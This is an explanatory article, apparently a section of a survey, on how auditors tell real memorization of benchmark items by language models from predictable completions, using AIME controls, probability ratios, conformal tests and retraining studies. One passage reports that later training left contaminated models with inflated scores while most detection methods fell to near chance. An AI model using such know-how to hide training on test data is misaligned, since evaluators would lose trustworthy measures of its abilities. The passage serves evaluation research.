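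The two counts can also change in different ways when the prompt changes. In the 2024 follow-up by Golchin and colleagues, exact and near-exact matches together made up 11% to 16.5% of GPT-4's completions, depending on the dataset, when the prompt included labels but no instruction or completed examples. With 100 or 200 examples, they made up 24% to 75%.

For two of the datasets, this combined rate levelled off after 25 examples, at around 40% for TREC (questions) and 53% for DBpedia (Wikipedia abstracts). As the researchers added more examples, however, near-exact matches gradually became exact. An auditor who reported only the combined rate would miss this change. Counting only exact matches might lead an auditor to conclude that the added examples had revealed many more memorized items, when GPT-4 had mostly become more precise on items it had already nearly matched.

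This shift can also change a verdict under the ten-item rule. A partition is judged clean if its sample has one near-exact match and nine inexact ones, but contaminated if a few more examples in the prompt make that one completion exact. The training data and the item that provides the evidence are the same in both cases. The two counts are therefore comparable between audits only if each auditor also reports how many examples the prompt contained.

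## When a match does not show memorization

To conclude from a match that a model memorized a text, an auditor needs two premises:

1. The completion matches the remainder.
2. A model that had never trained on the text would be very unlikely to produce that match.

Even a perfect grader can establish only the first premise, that the completion matches the remainder. The second depends on what a model that was not trained on the text would write after the same prefix. The completion and the remainder don't show this, so the auditor needs another test.

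Cooper and colleagues use an extreme case to separate the two premises. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them. It did so perfectly for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 entries written later. These perfect copies are exact matches, but they show only that the model can copy. Nobody would use this prompt in a real audit, but an ordinary prefix can also reveal much of the text that follows it.

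### False matches on new competition problems

Anand measured how often models complete problems that they should not have seen. He tested seven small open models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, half from the 2025 contest and half from 2026. The models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3, and one Olmo 3 model. Pooling their results gives 420 pairs of model and problem.

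| Share of the problem shown | Exact matches | ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

The rates rise at 80% because of how the problems end. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem whose answer is a fraction m/n often ends with "Find m + n." When the model is given the first 80% of a problem, that request can be all that remains to complete, and a model familiar with the competition can produce it even if the problem wasn't in its training data.

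The 2025 problems are imperfect controls because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 are recent enough to have trained on them, and similar versions of several problems were online before the contest. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models were finished. With an 80% prefix, the exact-match rate was 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which implies about 11% on the 2025 ones. Leaks, chance or the wording of the two sets may each explain part of that difference. Leaks can't explain all the false matches, since every model completed at least one 2026 problem exactly.

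These results change how to interpret the same models' matches on MATH-500, the older benchmark. The table gives exact-match rates with an 80% prefix.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.4% | 13.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12.6% | 10.0% |
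| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 11.7% |

Olmo's 11.0% on MATH-500 may not indicate contamination, since Olmo did slightly better on the AIME problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows stronger evidence of contamination because it matched nearly twice as many MATH-500 problems as AIME problems.

AIME is only a rough baseline for MATH-500, because its problems are usually longer and often end in a few standard ways. A 60% prefix leaves more text to predict in a longer problem, so the 0% result on AIME at that prefix does not rule out false exact matches on MATH-500.

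The sample is also small. A model with no false matches on 60 problems could still produce them up to 6% of the time. Pooling the models gives an upper limit of 0.9% for exact matches at a 60% prefix, but that calculation treats the 420 pairs as independent. All seven models completed the same 60 problems, so the uncertainty is greater than this limit suggests.

The study covers only mathematics, and no model has more than about seven billion parameters. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model produced more false exact matches at an 80% prefix, though in two of the families the difference was a single problem. If the pattern holds, leading commercial models would produce more false matches than these did.

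### Why short remainders are easy to match

Every additional word gives a model another chance to go wrong, and Anand's MATH-500 results show match rates falling as the remainder gets longer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the ROUGE-L threshold on 31.5% of problems with the shortest remainders, 22.8% of those with nine to 14 words left, 16.2% of those with 15 to 24, and 5.5% of those with the longest remainders.

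Only 55 problems had at least 25 words left. The two Qwen2.5 models produced a total of five matches on them, and the other five models produced none. These long matches separated the models much better than short ones did.

Anand expected stock phrases to explain many of the short matches. For example, "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data. Before running the main experiment, he predicted that at least 30% of the ROUGE-L matches would disappear once he allowed for wording that many problems share. To test this, he compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length, and discounted a match unless it scored higher than 99% of those comparisons. Only 21% of the 384 matches disappeared. Most of the rest seem to have been predictable from the particular problem, for example because the last words restated a quantity defined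 in the opening.

This finding exposes a weakness in methods that check only whether an ending is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose one based on a ratio of probabilities:

ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

Tiwari and colleagues count a passage as memorized only if both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p)/P(s) are high enough. P(s | p) is the probability that the model writes the remainder s after its real prefix p, and P(s) is the average probability of s after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. The end of "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" was only three times as likely after its real prefix as after random ones, while the end of "PLUS Gold certification Corsair Gold AX850" was 1,560 times as likely.

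In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55 to 90% of the passages that would count as memorized under an ordinary extraction test failed the second requirement. The failure rate was highest for four-token names. These percentages depend on a threshold that the researchers set using phrases they considered easy to predict, and they acknowledge that the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

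The ratio works well for famous names but can fail when the prefix determines the ending. "The cat waited at the top" is rare on its own but very likely after WNLI's sentence about the dog and the cat, so its ratio would be high even for a model that had never trained on WNLI.

### Comparing models on the same problem

Anand checks for this kind of predictability by testing other models on the same problem. If unrelated models also complete it, the ending is probably easy to guess. He calls a match specific to a model if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families is below 0.5. The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems with a match for two models of similar size.

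| Model and kind of match | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all matches | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific matches | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, all matches | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, specific matches | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

As the prefix grew, both models matched many more problems, but the share of specific matches barely changed. One would expect this if Qwen2.5 had memorized about a tenth of the benchmark and the additional matches came from endings that were easier to guess. The two models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

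This comparison can also remove real evidence of memorization, because if several families memorized the same problem, none of their matches would count as specific. That risk is serious for MATH-500, which is widely copied. The families also aren't fully independent, because the R1-Distill models started from Qwen2.5-Math models and the same company made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The specific rate is therefore better for finding a model that stands out than for estimating how much any model has memorized.

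### Short questions in the 2024 study

Anand's findings make it unclear whether every match in the 2024 study by Golchin and colleagues shows memorization. The study gave GPT-4 60 to 80% of each item's words. The questions in TREC, one of its four datasets, average ten words, so GPT-4 often had only two to four left to supply. In one published example, the prefix was "How many cubic feet of space does a" and GPT-4 correctly added "gallon of water occupy?" The prompt also included a label, in this case the one for questions whose answer is a number.

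With 25 or more examples in the prompt, GPT-4 matched about 40% of TREC items exactly or nearly exactly. Some of these matches were probably guesses, though the study didn't check this by testing new questions written in the same style. Even Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which had few specific matches, reached the ROUGE-L threshold 11.8% of the time on MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left. GPT-4 was a stronger model, had less text to supply, and had labels and examples to guide it.

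Short remainders don't explain all of the study's matches. GPT-4 also matched about 53% of the items from DBpedia, which consists of longer Wikipedia abstracts. The abstracts follow a pattern too, but a guess has to get more words right to match.

Golchin and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better on the datasets' tasks for items it had matched, and they present this as a benefit of memorization. Predictability could produce the same result, most clearly in WNLI. To complete a WNLI item, GPT-4 has to work out what a pronoun refers to, which is also what the benchmark tests. A model that works this out is more likely both to write the matching sentence and to answer correctly.

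For WNLI, the study reports a correlation of 1.00 between the match rate and performance, and attributes the entire improvement from adding examples to memorization. That correlation is based on five points, one for each number of examples in the prompt. The examples could have raised both the match rate and performance by teaching GPT-4 the format and the task.

### The cat at the top of the tree

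The sentence about the cat shows the same difficulty in a single item. When the instruction didn't name WNLI, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence that also mentioned the tree and the chase, so Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the match to contamination.

The GPT-3.5 results count against this argument. Naming WNLI raised the model's average ROUGE-L from 0.29 to 0.43 on the training split and from 0.32 to 0.42 on the validation split. Both increases were statistically significant, but the human experts found neither split contaminated. The experts could have missed contamination, since they judged only ten completions per split. A simpler explanation is that the guided instruction led GPT-3.5 to write short sentences in WNLI's usual form.

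GPT-4 improved much more, from 0.26 to 0.59 on the training split and from 0.36 to 0.63 on the validation split. It may well have memorized part of WNLI, but the sentence about the cat adds little evidence of this because the prompt allows almost no other answer in WNLI's style.

New items would provide a better comparison. An auditor could write "The nurse woke the patient because he was snoring", add the label indicating that the second sentence follows from the first, and tell GPT-4 to finish the pair as it appears in WNLI. The expected completion is "The patient was snoring." If GPT-4 produces the expected completion as often for a hundred such invented pairs as for real ones, its matches on the real ones are not evidence of memorization.

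### Testing a match against controls

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test called a conformal test:

1. Choose the texts to test and a set of matched controls, using the same rules for source, format and length.
2. Fix the prompt, the model's settings, the method of scoring and an acceptable false-positive rate.
3. Score every control and every text under test in exactly the same way.
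4. Claim memorization only for texts whose scores are high enough compared with the controls.

For N controls, the p-value of a text s is:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If the model has never seen s, and the auditor chose s in the same way as the controls, the score of s is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. So s has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 1% or less. The added ones count s, so the p-value can never be zero. With 60 controls, as in Anand's study, the lowest p-value is 1/61, or 1.6%. An auditor needs at least 99 controls to get a p-value of 1%.

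Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, which used 5,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 later passages as controls. With ten tokens left to complete, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The p-value of an exact match was 1.84%, which corresponds to 91 matching controls, since (1 + 91) / 5,001 ≈ 1.84%.

Predictability alone could account for roughly 24% of the matches on training passages (1.84 divided by 7.54), though this calculation doesn't show which ones. That share is much larger than the p-value of 1.84% because the p-value is a share of passages rather than of matches, and most passages produce no match.

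An auditor can use the same two rates to update the odds that a passage was in the training data. Starting from even odds, a ten-token match multiplies the odds by about four, which raises the probability to about 80%. A 50-token match multiplies them by about 18, which raises it to about 95%. The 50-token figures are probably too low, because the only control that matched at that length turned out to have a source in the training data.

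An auditor who can read token probabilities can score each text by the probability of its whole remainder instead of a yes or no. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a ten-token remainder needs a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because some controls are almost that predictable. A 50-token remainder needs a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the ten-token remainders and 2.64% of the 50-token ones, even though the longer remainders produced far fewer exact matches.

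The test also works with a grader's labels, since the score can be any fixed measure. Suppose an auditor has 99 controls, and the grader labels two near-exact and none exact. A tested text with a near-exact completion then has a p-value of (1 + 2) / 100, or 3%, and one with an exact match has a p-value of 1%. The grader's mistakes don't undermine these p-values as long as it makes them equally often on controls and on tested texts that the model hasn't seen. To help keep the error rates equal, the auditor should mix the two groups before grading and leave out of the prompt which group each text came from.

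The guarantee applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 500 unseen texts at a 1% level would make up to about five false claims on average.

Finding good controls is harder than calculating the p-value. If the controls are less predictable than the texts under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false claims of memorization. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high, which makes the test more conservative. Using recent controls doesn't rule this out, because new pages often quote old ones. Some texts have no close control. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an auditor would have to use other mysteries and report that the comparison is looser.

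### Completing text after its removal

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tests the second premise more directly by retraining models without the text. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases where it reproduced the next 25. This produced 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

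Researchers deleted every exact copy of sequences that a language model had completed from its training data, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

The 40% is the share of the first model's matches that didn't depend on an exact copy of the sequence being in the training data. It is not a false-positive rate for ordinary text, because the researchers chose sequences that the first model had already completed. The share may be high because widely repeated text is easy to memorize and likely to survive deletion in slightly different copies. The researchers searched for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen sequences and found some for each. After the stricter deletion, more of the remaining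 matches were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a sequence with near-duplicates in the training data isn't unseen. If the model trained on a copy with a different comma, reproducing the original still reflects memorization. They also think it goes too far to call extraction unreliable evidence, because a negative result for one extraction method has no bearing on calibrated claims made with another.

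The reply is persuasive for close copies, but it depends on how much two texts can differ and still count as the same. The search for near-duplicates accepted texts up to almost 20 edits away, while Cooper and colleagues usually allow five. Some of the neighbours that helped the retrained model may therefore exceed their own limit.

The two studies disagree more about what counts as the text than about the facts. The retraining study also found that most of the completed sequences either had similar sequences in the training data or were simple enough to predict easily. A benchmark auditor would still count a slightly altered copy of a question as a leak. A publisher who wants to prove that a company used a particular file needs more than a match, because the model could have memorized the passage from a quotation elsewhere.

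A second experiment in the retraining study was designed to show the same thing. It trained models on many corrupted copies of three recent texts, for example with half of the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce one of the texts word for word. Searching the training data for long passages from that text would have found nothing, although the copies together contained almost all of its information.

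### Memorization that produces no match

A completion test can also miss memorized text. Golchin and colleagues argue that if a capable, instruction-following model fails to reproduce an item, it is reasonable to conclude that the item wasn't in its training data. Cooper and colleagues reject this inference because a model may not memorize everything it trains on or reproduce everything it has memorized.

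Refusals are the most visible problem. In a pilot for the 2024 study, safety filters against copyrighted text stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from completing dataset items. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble keeping to the required output, especially when the prompt contained many examples. The researchers therefore used only GPT-4. The other models may have memorized just as much, but the pilot couldn't show it. If an auditor counts refusals as inexact matches, a model with a stricter filter will appear to have memorized less.

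Later training can also remove the matches. The developer of the R1-Distill models made them by training versions of Qwen2.5-Math on the output of a stronger model, a process called distillation. Anand cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly after a 60% prefix. In his own test, the distilled version completed 2.6%. The distilled model may still benefit from having trained on the benchmark even though it rarely recites the problems, but Anand doesn't claim to have proved this, because he didn't test for that benefit.

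Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, did measure the benefit of training on benchmark questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions in six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. Its average score rose to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after similar training without the benchmark questions. The best of ten detection methods scored 89% at separating the questions the model had seen from the others, where 50% is chance.

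They then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions from outside the benchmarks. Detection became less accurate, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages with clean data. In a second scenario, Wang and colleagues started with models that could already reason and, as the last step, trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Almost all the detection methods then did little better than chance, because the models had become more confident on similar unseen questions too, which removed the difference that the methods rely on.

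Many of these methods use the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about completion tests. The results still show that a model can keep an inflated score after the usual signs of contamination have faded.

Even without refusals or later training, a text can be in the training data and produce no match. Anand took a 15-word extract from the middle of each of the 346 MATH-500 problems that were long enough, and found 183 of the extracts in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 reached the ROUGE-L threshold on one of the 28 problems whose extract appeared in a large collection of web pages, and on 16 of the 163 whose extract he didn't find. Its matches seem to depend more on how predictable a problem is than on whether it had been online. Anand couldn't search Olmo 3's own data, so these figures don't show how often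 the test misses a memorized problem.

Books provide clearer evidence of how much a completion test can miss. Cooper and colleagues compared passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with a control, a later book by the same author with its quotations of older text removed. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the control. As described earlier, repeated sampling was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. Another novel in the training data, *Killer Instinct*, had just one passage that was more probable than its control.

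An auditor can check whether the prompt works by including a text that the model has almost certainly memorized, such as the opening of a famous speech. If the model refuses to continue that text too, its failure to complete the benchmark is not evidence for or against contamination.
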